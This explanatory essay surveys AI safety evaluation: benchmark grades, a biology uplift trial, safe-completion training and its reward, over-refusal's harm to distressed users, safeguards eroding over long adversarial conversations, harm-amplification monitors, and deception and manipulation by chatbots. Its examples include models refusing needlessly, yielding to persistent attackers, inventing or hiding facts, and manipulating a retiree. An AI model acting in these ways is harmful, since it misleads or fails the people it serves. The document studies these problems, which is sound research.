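A grade of "Good" is less reassuring than it sounds. The jailbreak benchmark's scale sets the boundaries between grades at violation rates of 7.7%, 23.1% and 46.3%, which implies that the reference violates the standard in about 15% of its answers. A system can therefore be graded Good even if more than a fifth of its answers violate the standard. MLCommons warns that a good grade means only that a system is no riskier than the reference within the tested scope, not that it is safe.

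Other benchmarks have the opposite problem, with almost every system scoring near the top. HELM Safety combines five test sets on bias, self-harm, harassment, adversarial conversations and excessive caution. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, most models from 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1 on it. The survey suggests that the tests may no longer distinguish between leading models.

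AILuminate's overall grade is a poor guide to directly dangerous outputs because it counts a missing disclaimer on pension advice as a violation alongside instructions for a weapon. A reader who cares about weapons needs the separate grade for that category. The benchmark also counts only violations, so a chatbot that refused every request would earn a grade of Excellent. MLCommons excludes hazards that need longer context or repeated interactions because AILuminate uses single prompts.

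### Trials that measure what people can do

A benchmark can show that a model gives dangerous-looking instructions, but not that anyone could follow them. In uplift trials, researchers test this by giving only some participants access to AI and comparing what the two groups achieve.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report a trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions to work alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

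Participants had a goal for each task but no protocol. They had to work out the method and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked. The people judging the results did not know who had used AI. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without safety classifiers, the separate programs that detect and block dangerous exchanges. The trial therefore measured the help these models could give, which may be more than the public versions would have given.

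The main outcome was completing the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

The trial had only nine successes in total, too few to measure the effect precisely. The data are compatible with AI users being anywhere from about a quarter as likely to succeed as people without AI to 2.6 times as likely, so the result does not show that the models were useless. Even ten successes against five would not have met the usual standard for statistical significance.

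The other results suggest a modest benefit from AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The AI group succeeded at this task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

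Because so few people had finished the tasks, the researchers then added an analysis that combined the results of all five. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is the trial's best single estimate of uplift, but its range includes no effect, and it deserves less weight than a result planned in advance.

The models were good at step-by-step instructions for growing cells but bad at DNA assembly, where they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group placed its first orders for materials sooner than the internet group, but was about as likely to order the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the weeks, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it grew more convinced that it would have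 helped.

The trial used older models, which limits what it can show about AI in late 2026. A newer model that gets the DNA sequences right would remove one of the AI group's main obstacles, and people have had another year to learn how to use these systems. But a better model doesn't give a novice steady hands or practice at keeping a sample sterile. Only another trial could show how much the improvements matter.

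The trial also differed from a real attack, and it isn't clear which way the differences bias the result. The researchers provided a laboratory, which an attacker would have to find, but an attacker might have more than eight weeks or a trained colleague. The trial doesn't show how much AI helps people who already know biology, who might be better at spotting a wrong sequence.

Hong and colleagues rightly conclude that tests of a model's knowledge need checking in a physical laboratory. Leading models outperform experts on written tests of laboratory protocols and troubleshooting, yet 73 of the 77 novices who used such models didn't finish the core tasks. Hazard benchmarks have a related weakness, because they could count a confident protocol with the wrong DNA sequence as a violation even though it would fail in practice.

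Uplift trials are slow, however. This one ended in August 2025 and its results came out the following February, but developers have to decide sooner than that whether a model is safe to release. Cyber capability is easier to test quickly, because a program either breaks into a practice system or doesn't. OpenAI's model Astra neared the critical threshold for this capability in August 2026. An agent may carry out a cyberattack itself, so testers also need benchmarks of agent misuse, which score actions as well as text.

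### From refusals to safe completions

Developers traditionally trained models to decide which requests to answer and which to refuse. This works for openly malicious requests but is unreliable when the intent is unclear. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI asked the company's model o3 for the same technical details about fireworks in two different wordings. It answered one request in full and refused the other, although any danger from the information was the same.

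Their alternative is safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5. The model learns to choose between three ways of responding:

- A **direct answer** deals fully with a harmless request.
- A **safe completion** gives general guidance and leaves out the details that would make it dangerous.
- A **refusal with redirection** declines, briefly explains why, and offers a constructive alternative.

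OpenAI first gives a model prompts together with the written safety policy, and the model reasons about the policy before answering. A second model removes examples with unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains the new model on the remaining examples but leaves the policy out of the prompts, so the new model has to learn to apply the rules without being shown them.

The second stage is reinforcement learning with two scoring models. One rates an answer's helpfulness, *h*, and the other rates its safety, *s*, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

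*r* = *h* × *s*

An answer can be helpful by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative. The table uses made-up scores to show how the reward might work for a dual-use request.

| Answer | Helpfulness (*h*) | Safety (*s*) | Reward (*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Safe partial help | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

The bare refusal receives only slightly more reward than full compliance, while safe partial help receives six times as much as either. A system that rewarded only correct refusals would give the model no incentive to offer such help.

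OpenAI multiplies the two scores, so a completely unsafe answer scores zero, however helpful it is. If OpenAI added them instead, an extremely helpful but completely unsafe answer would score 1 + 0, the same as a safe but useless one.

Multiplying the two scores still rewards trading a little safety for more helpfulness in some cases. An answer with a helpfulness of 0.9 and a safety of 0.7 would earn 0.63, slightly more than the safe partial help in the table, so the model could learn to accept a minor violation if it gained enough helpfulness. How often this happens depends on how strictly the safety scorer rates borderline answers.

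### The evidence for safe completions

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, more than half of them about illicit acts. In a controlled experiment, they compared two models that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3, which was trained to refuse, with GPT-5 Thinking, which was trained to give safe completions.

In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and kept safety about the same on benign and malicious ones. It also made the safe answers more helpful, by more than one point on a four-point scale for malicious prompts, which the older model mostly refused. Safety dropped slightly in one category, malicious prompts about illicit acts. This may be because the reward lets the model trade some safety for helpfulness, though other explanations are possible.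 Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably less severe.

GPT-5 Thinking scored higher than o3 on safety, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. On a separate set of 620 prompts related to biological risk, 42.7% of the o3 answers that graders judged unsafe had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking.

These percentages cover only unsafe answers, so 14.7% is the share of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers about biology that were seriously harmful, not the share of all its answers about biology. GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe answers than o3, so the rate of seriously harmful answers across all the prompts fell by more than the two percentages suggest.

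It is less clear how much of this improvement came from safe-completion training, because the two models also differ in architecture, training data and general capability. In the controlled comparison, safe completions made answers about biological risk about half a point more helpful, but the rate of safe answers only matched the older method's. This gain is much smaller than the headline result, but it is still useful, since a biology student gets a better answer with no apparent loss of safety.

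OpenAI also developed the method, chose the prompts and used its own models for most of the grading. It asked outside reviewers to compare answers to 2,000 prompts without seeing the company's policy. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% for the other model, and more often preferred its answers for helpfulness. This makes it less likely that the results just reflect OpenAI's own rules. However, reviewers without specialist knowledge may not recognize which details would help someone cause harm, so an independent test with expert graders would be more convincing.

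### When refusing does harm

Many safety tests count a refusal as a success. A model therefore loses no points for over-refusal (declining requests it could safely answer), even when this leaves the person asking considerably worse off.

In *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners who work with vulnerable young people, including social workers, therapists and psychologists. Each read two or three invented messages from a child in difficulty, with real chatbot replies. The practitioners worried that a flat refusal could leave the child worse off. One said that if a child who had always heard that nobody would help finally asked a chatbot and got nothing, the child might conclude that asking is pointless.

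The practitioners didn't want chatbots to answer everything, either. Some replies gave information that could be dangerous to a child in crisis, and others missed the danger in a harmless-looking request, which is a form of indirect harm. The practitioners preferred replies that acknowledged the child's feelings, asked about the situation and pointed to a person who could help. This resembles OpenAI's refusal with redirection, but the practitioners noticed that redirection can fail. For example, a girl who doesn't think of her relationship as abusive may never call a helpline with "sexual assault" in its name.

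Adults using chatbots for mental health support have more mixed views. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals, and interviewed 16 of them at length. Participants rated examples of refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Users' ratings averaged 3.64 and professionals' averaged 4.07, both close to the midpoint of 4. The examples came mainly from complaints in the news and on Reddit, so refusals in general might have scored better.

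The interviews show why the averages are close to the middle. One man mentioned to a chatbot that drinking tired him more as he got older, and found it patronizing when it told him to see a doctor. Another was furious when ChatGPT told him to seek help but later decided it had been right. The professionals mostly supported referrals to human care, even when the chatbot handled them clumsily.

One user preferred blunt refusals to gentle redirections, because with a blunt refusal she at least knew what had happened. If a model giving a safe completion quietly leaves something out, the user may mistake a partial answer for a complete one. The obvious remedy is for the model to say that it has left something out, as GPT-5 did in the fireworks example.

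Both studies are small and concern people in distress, so they give no reason to think that a model should help with weapons. But they show that a refusal rate can't serve as a general measure of safety. A better test would check whether the answer enables harm and, separately, whether it leaves the person better or worse off. The second check is much harder to automate.

### A mechanism that different harms share

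Models may produce dangerous and offensive answers through a shared mechanism, even though benchmarks put them in separate categories. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examines which of a model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training, are necessary for harmful answers. It focuses mainly on three open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

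Removing around one in 100,000 of the parameters, or fewer, greatly reduced harmful answers and left most other abilities largely intact. Parameters that the researchers identified from one type of harm also mattered for the others. For example, removing those linked to malicious software reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm.

This suggests that a safeguard designed for one kind of harmful answer could help against others, and that a failure in one category may mean that others are at risk too. The categories are still worth keeping separate, because hate speech and malicious software affect people in very different ways, whatever happens inside the model.

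The altered models could still recognize harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them, so the ability to produce harmful content seems to be partly separate from the ability to recognize it. They also became overcautious and refused ordinary questions about money more often. The method is therefore not ready to use as a safeguard, and Orgad and colleagues present it mainly as a way to study models.

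They found the clearest separation in models that had already received safety training, and think that learning to refuse may concentrate the parameters behind harmful answers. If so, the shared mechanism might cover only the kinds of answer that developers train models to refuse. There is little reason to expect it to cover bad career advice, since no developer trains a model to refuse requests for career advice.

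### Safety over long conversations

Even for directly dangerous outputs, a model's first answer doesn't reliably predict its later ones. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) measured how often three open models still gave safe answers to a persistent adversarial user. The two harmful requests concerned medical advice and weapons. The study compared conversations of 11 messages, 6 of them from the model, with conversations of 101 messages, 51 of them from the model.

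| Model | Request | Safe at first reply | Safe at turn 11 | Safe at turn 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

All three models would have scored perfectly on a single-turn test of the weapons request. By turn 11, between 39% and 48% of their replies to it were unsafe, and by turn 101, between 56% and 64% were. Most of the decline in safety happened by turn 11, so a fairly short multi-turn test would have revealed the problem, though not its full extent.

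The rates describe replies at one point in the conversation, but a person looking for dangerous information may need only one unsafe reply at any point. If 64% of the conversations with Gemma contained an unsafe reply at turn 101, the share with an unsafe reply at any turn is at least 64%, and may be higher because conversations that were safe at turn 101 could have contained one earlier.

"Unsafe" here means that one automated classifier flagged the reply. The classifier did not establish that the information was correct or usable, and the smallest of these models, with 3 billion parameters, may well give weapons advice that doesn't work. The figures therefore show that the models' safeguards weakened, but they don't measure how much the replies would help a user cause harm.

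Two requests are also too few to estimate how common the decline is, and the largest commercial models might behave differently. Salmani and Lewis cannot say whether length itself was the cause, because the user's messages and the model's own replies build up as the conversation gets longer. They found that the models' safety kept falling in some stretches where the user's messages were becoming less openly harmful. A filter that checks each message by itself could miss this, so they suggest that safeguards add up the signs of risk over the whole conversation and respond more firmly when a user keeps pursuing the same harmful goal.

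## Harmless-looking requests with harmful consequences

Safeguards against dangerous answers depend on the request or the answer looking dangerous. If a woman with no savings asks a chatbot for a resignation letter, neither the request nor the letter looks dangerous. But even if the letter is excellent, she may be unable to pay her rent a month after sending it.

### What makes a harm indirect

Indirect harm occurs when someone acts on the answer to a harmless-looking request and this has a bad consequence that wasn't obvious at first. Neither the request nor the answer breaks a rule. The consequence must also be foreseeable, because otherwise the category would include all advice that turned out badly, even through bad luck.

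Dual-use requests are a concern because the user may intend harm. The woman who wants to resign intends none, and she is the one who suffers. A useful check for this kind of request, from the 2026 AI agent study *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, is whether a reasonable user could give the instruction without knowing about the potential harm.

Indirect harm also differs from factual error. The man who asked about his blood pressure tablets got a wrong answer, which a doctor could have corrected. The woman's resignation letter had no errors to correct, but she needed the AI to ask her about money.

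In *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025) distinguish between how risky a request sounds and how risky its outcome is. "How to kill a Python process" sounds violent but is only about stopping a program, while a question about robbing a bank in a video game may get an answer that would work in a real bank. They tested 12 models on 600 requests and found that models which resisted disguised harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones. The bank question is still a dangerous request in disguise, though, so a model could pass this test and still miss the problem with the resignation letter.

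### Harm to people nobody mentioned

The definition is harder to apply when the person asking isn't the one who gets hurt. Suppose a council officer asks how to cut the cost of the town's buses, and a chatbot recommends replacing cash fares with a phone app. The plan is legal and would save money. But neither the officer nor the chatbot mentions the older passengers without smartphones, who stop travelling when they can no longer pay in cash.

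This is indirect harm, because anyone who had asked which passengers pay cash would have foreseen it. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a real policy with this kind of effect. Medicare Part D, an American programme from 2006, was meant to make medicines affordable for older people, but it unexpectedly created barriers for people on low incomes.

The bus plan might still be a good one. If the savings keep three rural routes open, more people may gain than lose. The older passengers' setback still counts as a harm, but it doesn't show that the advice was wrong.

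The harm also stops being indirect once someone points it out. If the chatbot mentions passengers without phones and the officer goes ahead anyway, the officer has made a trade-off that voters can judge. A safeguard can therefore do a lot of good by telling the decision-maker about the consequence, without blocking anything.

### Simulating what happens after the advice

Sun and colleagues define indirect harm more loosely, as "negative consequences that are not immediately obvious". They built a method that uses a language model to imagine what would happen if people followed a piece of advice:

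1. The base model, which is the one they want to improve, answers the request.
2. An event model lists events that the answer could cause, then events that those could cause, and so on. It rates the likelihood and severity of each event as low, medium or high, and its timing as immediate (days), short-term (months) or long-term (years). The search stops at a set depth, or when all the events at one level are unlikely.
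3. The system keeps the events that rank highest for likelihood and severity, and a model identifies the groups of people that each would affect, for better or worse.
4. The event model describes how each of the most affected groups would experience the event and what would concern them.
5. The base model receives this simulated feedback, along with a summary of the main events, and rewrites its answer. The process can then repeat.

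For the bus plan, the event model might predict that drivers will stop taking cash within days, some older passengers will stop travelling within months, and more of them will then miss hospital appointments. Simulated feedback from these passengers might lead the base model to recommend keeping a cash option.

The search needs much more computation with each added level. If each event leads to five more, four levels contain 780 events (5 + 25 + 125 + 625). Sun and colleagues therefore also use the revised answers as training data, so the base model can learn to give better answers without running the simulation each time.

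They do this with direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt. For a preferred answer *w* and a less preferred answer *l*, training reduces the loss

*L* = −log σ(β[log(*P*(*w*)/*P*₀(*w*)) − log(*P*(*l*)/*P*₀(*l*))])

*P* is the probability the model in training assigns to an answer, *P*₀ is the probability the original model assigned to it, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. β controls how closely the model stays to the original, and Sun and colleagues set it to 0.1. At the start, *P* equals *P*₀ and the loss is 0.69. If the model becomes twice as likely to give the revised answer and half as likely to give the other one, the loss falls to 0.63.

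Unlike training on users' later judgments, this method doesn't require following up with real people. That makes it much cheaper, but the simulation is never corrected using real outcomes.

### How well the simulation worked

To test the method on indirect harm, Sun and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100 prompts about subjects such as education, work and relationships. Human annotators checked and labelled the prompts. The researchers report that the method improved recognition of the indirectly harmful ones by over 20%.

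It is unclear how well this result carries over to real requests. A model wrote the prompts, and the annotators read model-drafted lists of possible consequences before labelling each prompt. The method also relies on a model to predict consequences, so the test may favour harms that models can easily predict. Accuracy on this test doesn't show how often the method would raise false alarms in ordinary use, or whether its advice would help anyone.

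The researchers also compared the quality of answers to 100 prompts from each of three existing safety benchmarks. GPT-4o judged which of two answers was better. The table compares the simulation with multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model criticize one another's answers.

| Benchmark | Vicuna 13B: win / tie / loss | GPT-4o-mini: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 92% / 6% / 2% | 99% / 1% / 0% |
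| SafeRLHF | 76% / 10% / 14% | 61% / 21% / 18% |
| WildGuardMix | 54% / 21% / 25% | 50% / 11% / 39% |

The average win rate is 74% for Vicuna and 70% for GPT-4o-mini. But these benchmarks consist largely of harmful requests, either open or disguised, so the win rates are weak evidence about indirect harm. The Vicuna model was also an "uncensored" version, which left plenty of room for improvement.

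Using GPT-4o as the judge creates another problem, because it may score answers higher for discussing consequences, even unrealistic ones. It may also miss the same consequences as GPT-4o-mini, which simulated the events. If neither model accounts for the passengers without phones, an answer that leaves them out can still win.

Two of the case studies show why predicting a consequence isn't enough. In one, the researchers disguised the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a request for software that detects an emissions test and adjusts the engine. The model's first answer helped, but after the simulation predicted investigations and public anger, the revised answer advised against the plan. However, the famous scandal was still in the model's training data even though the request left out the company's name, so the model may have reproduced the known outcome rather than predicted it. In the other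 case, a user planned to rob a shop and asked how long his cousin should wait in the car. The simulation predicted the consequences well, but the revised answer still advised him to keep the wait as short as possible.

All of these models are now old. The method helped GPT-4o-mini less than Vicuna on SafeRLHF, and Sun and colleagues suggest that the better-trained model may already have learned more about consequences. It would take a new test to find out whether a model from late 2026 would gain even less from the method or simulate events much more accurately.

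### When a conversation amplifies harm

A series of harmless-looking requests can also hide a harmful plan. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2026) studies "harm amplification", in which extended conversations let malicious users achieve harmful results beyond their own abilities. A model can supply expertise, for example by helping a novice debug malicious software, or increase the scale of an operation, for example by writing hundreds of personalized scam emails.

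The HarmAmp benchmark has 432 malicious scenarios and 446 benign ones. In each malicious scenario, the user needs more help than a web search provides, wants something usable such as working code, and would naturally need at least three stages to get it. Another model plays the user and follows a plan for the conversation.

Guo and colleagues also trained TrajSafe, a small model that monitors the conversation and gives the chatbot private instructions. It can leave the chatbot alone, or tell it to ask about the user's intent, limit what it provides, steer towards a safer goal or refuse. In training, TrajSafe's reward is

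*R* = ½(1 − *h*) + ½*s*

where *h* is the harmfulness of the conversation and *s* is a score for intervening only when necessary. In a malicious conversation, one or two interventions earn the full *s* of 1. In a benign conversation, only silence does. If TrajSafe intervenes once in a benign conversation of four turns, *s* drops to 0.225 and the reward falls from 1 to 0.61, even though nothing harmful happened.

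| Chatbot | Harmful results, single request | Harmful results, conversation | Harmful results, conversation with TrajSafe | Benign conversations with a needless refusal, before and after TrajSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.9% | 86.4% | 9.9% | 8.9% → 11.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 42.4% | 0.8% | 21.2% → 21.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 14.4% | 0.8% | 12.3% → 15.1% |

The best competing filter reduced Llama's rate of harmful conversations to 29.6%, but it caused needless refusals in more than half of the benign ones. TrajSafe's results are much better, although simulated attackers may be easier to stop than real ones. Guo and colleagues chose HarmAmp's scenarios with uplift in mind, but the harm score records only whether the chatbot produced something harmful, not how much more the user could do as a result.

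Harm amplification differs from indirect harm because it assumes a malicious user. TrajSafe is trained to detect a hidden goal, and the woman who wants to resign doesn't have one. But one of its actions, asking the user a question before helping, would suit her case well.

### Cascades inside AI products

Some harmful consequences start before the user acts on any advice. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, point out that a chatbot usually combines parts that different organizations control, such as a language model, a safety filter and a customer database. They use "cascade" for the way these parts affect one another, whereas Sun and colleagues follow chains of events through society.

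One example is a mental health chatbot at a company. An employee writes that he feels overwhelmed. The system retrieves his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the case as a crisis. A language model then writes a therapeutic reply, and the company ends up with a formal report about a moment of stress. Each part may have worked as intended, so each could pass if tested separately.

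Testing the finished product might reveal the unwanted report but not its cause. Neumann and Singh want evaluators to trace data from one part to the next and to test different combinations of settings. This seems sensible, but their argument is conceptual and they report no experiment, so they don't show how many harms such tests would catch. Tracing also requires access that perhaps no single organization has, and publishing the details could help attackers.

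### Whether the predictions are good enough

Any method that warns people about consequences depends on predicting them. Of the errors that Sun and colleagues found in their simulated chains of events, they classified 71.6% as causal, meaning that one event wouldn't plausibly lead to the next.

Newer models look more promising. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested how well models could forecast the results of economic studies from the studies' plans. The results came out after the models' training data ended. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely results vary between people). Its mean squared error, which gives large misses extra weight, was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect.

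Making these forecasts is easier than foreseeing an indirect harm, because the plans specified which outcomes to predict. A forecaster asked how an app affects older passengers' travel already knows to think about older passengers. Few of the effects in the sample were negative, so the study is also weaker evidence about predicting harm than about predicting benefit.

*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested four models on 40 published policy results. One case was a well-known study of daycare centres, in which fining parents for collecting their children late made more parents late. The models got this right only 39% of the time. Asking the same question ten times and taking the most common answer barely helped on surprising results, because the models tended to repeat the same mistake. On the harder questions about surprising results, GPT-5.2 scored 94.5%, while GPT-4.1 scored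 43.2%. Overall accuracy on the harder questions was about the same for surprising and obvious results, so the study doesn't establish that surprising consequences are harder to predict.

### Responsibility for distant consequences

A chatbot's developer might not be responsible for preventing a harm, even one it could foresee. The woman chose to resign, and many other things affected whether she could pay her rent. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) quotes Anthropic's guidance for its model Claude, which lists how directly the model causes a harm as one factor in weighing it. Other factors include the harm's probability, its severity, the number of people affected and whether the user consented to the risk.

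Users don't always act on advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites research by Luettgau and colleagues (2025) in which people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships. But *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found that neither AI nor human advice changed what people did when they had a real incentive. That experiment tested prosocial choices, such as how much to give, and people may be more willing to follow advice about their own jobs.

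A chatbot deserves less blame when its answer is only a distant cause of harm, but that distance is a weaker reason to leave out a useful warning. Adding a sentence about savings takes almost no effort, whoever would be at fault. The user's consent also matters more when the risk is her own. The council officer can't consent for passengers who don't know about the plan.

### Which consequences to mention

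A chatbot that listed every possible consequence would be unbearable to use. In *SafetyAnalyst*, Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) had models list the people a response might affect, the actions that might affect them and the effects of each action. On average, the models named more than ten groups or individuals per prompt, with three to ten actions for each and three to seven effects per action. That comes to roughly 90 or more effects per prompt.

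*Second-Order Policy Effects as State Transitions* (Shu, 2026) uses 96 public policies to illustrate the trade-off between missing important side effects and giving irrelevant warnings. A simulator that always flagged all seven types of side effect missed none of the important ones, but only 42% of its warnings were relevant. When it was limited to two types per policy, 79% of its warnings were relevant and it still found 74% of the important side effects. This is weak evidence about chatbots, because the simulator used fixed rules and Shu coded the cases himself, but it suggests that a short list of warnings can cover most of the important side effects.

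Caution can also do harm. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compared chatbots' advice with an online community's and found that the chatbots hedged most on subjects such as abuse and threats to safety, where the community was most likely to tell people to leave. Someone in danger may need clear encouragement to go more than a balanced list of risks.

One way to choose is to compare the expected benefit of a warning with the cost of reading it. A warning is worth including if

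*p* × *a* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the user faces the problem without realizing it, *a* is the chance that a warning would prevent the loss, *L* is the size of the loss and *c* is the cost of the warning to each user. Suppose that 2% of people who ask for a resignation letter haven't thought about money, that a warning would help a quarter of them, and that each would avoid losing £4,000. The warning is then worth £20 per request (0.02 × 0.25 × 4,000), far more than a few seconds of reading. If only one person in a million had the problem, it would be worth a tenth of a penny. These numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to get, but even rough estimates would rule out most of the 90 effects.

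A reasonable standard for how much a chatbot should foresee is what a competent adviser in the field would raise, given the same facts and the chance to ask a question or two. A careers adviser, for example, would ask about savings, and a transport planner would ask who pays cash. Holding a chatbot to what an ordinary user would notice is too lenient, because users need help with what they haven't noticed, while expecting it to anticipate anything a huge simulation might turn up is too strict.

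In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026), lawyers reviewed chatbots' answers to problems based on the accounts of people who had sought legal help. They found that the chatbots failed to ask for relevant facts, and they worried that the advice would discourage immigrants from seeking legal relief available to them.

The standard would resolve much of the complaint about paternalism, because a good adviser mentions the main risk once and then helps. It would also change as knowledge grows. Before the daycare study, few advisers would have predicted that fines would make more parents late, but an adviser who has read the study should mention the possibility.

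Researchers could test chatbots against this standard by showing professionals a mix of risky and harmless requests and recording which concerns they would raise. The professionals would have to answer without knowing what happened next, since almost any bad outcome looks foreseeable afterwards. They would sometimes disagree, and many everyday questions don't belong to any profession. If someone asks whether to lend his brother money, the developer would have to decide whose judgment the chatbot should match.

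## Misleading outputs: false, selective and manipulative

A misleading output harms people by leaving them with a false belief, which it can do even if every sentence in it is true. This differs from the resignation letter, which was accurate but still led to harm.

### One answer in five versions

Suppose a retired woman has saved £30,000 to replace her roof in two years' time. She asks a chatbot on an investment company's website whether one of the company's funds would be a safe place for the money until then. The fund has grown by an average of 9% a year over ten years, but lost 38% in one of those years. Anyone who withdraws money within three years pays a 5% charge. The table lists five bad answers to her question.

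| Kind | What the chatbot writes | What has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | "There is no charge for early withdrawal." | The company's records are out of date, and the chatbot repeats them faithfully |
| Fabrication | "The charge for early withdrawal is 1%." | The records don't mention a charge, so the chatbot makes one up |
| Selective truth | "The fund has grown by an average of 9% a year." | The chatbot leaves out the 38% loss |
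| Deception | "The fund has never had a losing year." | The records show the loss, and the chatbot denies it so that she will invest |
| Manipulation | "You don't want to be a burden on your children. Decide tonight, before you lose your nerve." | The chatbot works on her guilt and gives her no reason to think the fund is safe |

The company can fix the honest error by updating its records, but that won't fix the fabrication if the chatbot invents a figure whenever one is missing. Researchers often call both hallucination. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) separates hallucinations that reflect a model's mistaken beliefs from those it produces regardless of what it believes. The title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech made without concern for the truth.

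Every answer leaves something out, so selection is a fault only when the missing fact would change the reader's conclusion about what she asked. The saver asked about safety, so the answer should include the 38% loss but can omit the fund manager's name. Liang and colleagues use "paltering" to mean literally true statements intended to mislead. A chatbot that leaves out the loss only to keep its answer short isn't paltering, but the saver is just as misinformed.

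Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a study from Google DeepMind, describe deception as deliberately causing false beliefs. Four conditions make this more precise. A system deceives a person about a claim if:

- its output causes the person to believe the claim
- the claim is false
- the system does not itself treat the claim as true
- it produces the output in order to bring about the belief

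The last two conditions are hard to apply to software, since people disagree about whether a language model believes or intends anything. Liang and colleagues avoid this problem by asking how the model represents the facts internally and which outcomes it prioritizes. A tester could, for instance, vary whether the company earns a commission on the fund. If the chatbot mentions the losing year only when there is no commission, that is reasonable evidence that the fourth condition is met.

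Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as influencing someone's decision by deliberately bypassing or weakening their capacity to reason. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if these survive the person's scrutiny. On this account, deception is a kind of manipulation and deliberate paltering is a kind of deception, so the rows of the table overlap. The fifth answer might be manipulative without being misleading, because the saver may know that the fund is risky and invest anyway out of guilt. The same tests and laws tend to cover both manipulative and misleading answers.

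### Telling error from indifference

An honest error and a fabrication look alike because each is a confident sentence about a charge. To tell them apart, a tester needs some idea of what the model internally treats as true, as well as what it writes.

Liang and colleagues propose a measure called the Bullshit Index. For each of many statements, they record the probability *p* that the model assigns to the statement being true, and whether the model claims that it is true (*y* = 1) or false (*y* = 0). The index is

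BI = 1 − |*r*|

where *r* is the correlation between *p* and *y*. The table works this out for three invented models and four statements.

| Probability the model assigns | Sincere model claims | Indifferent model claims | Lying model claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | True | True | False |
| 0.8 | True | False | False |
| 0.2 | False | False | True |
| 0.1 | False | True | True |
| Correlation *r* | 0.99 | 0 | −0.99 |
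| Bullshit Index | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |

A model that always states the opposite of the truth gets the same low score as a sincere one, because lying that consistently requires keeping careful track of the truth. The sign of *r* distinguishes the two. A model that is sincerely wrong also gets a low score, as it should.

The measure depends on *p*, which the researchers obtain by asking the model a multiple-choice question and recording the probability of the first piece of its answer. That is a reasonable stand-in for a belief, but a model might represent a fact differently when answering a quiz than when selling something.

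### How training can reward misleading answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can make a chatbot misleading even if its developers don't intend it to. When human raters can't check whether answers are correct, they approve the ones that seem correct, so the model can raise its score by becoming more convincing.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) suggested that a model might learn to manipulate because authoritative language could fool the people who label its answers. It also gave a simpler explanation, that novels and other training texts contain plenty of manipulation for a model to imitate, much of it too subtle to filter out.

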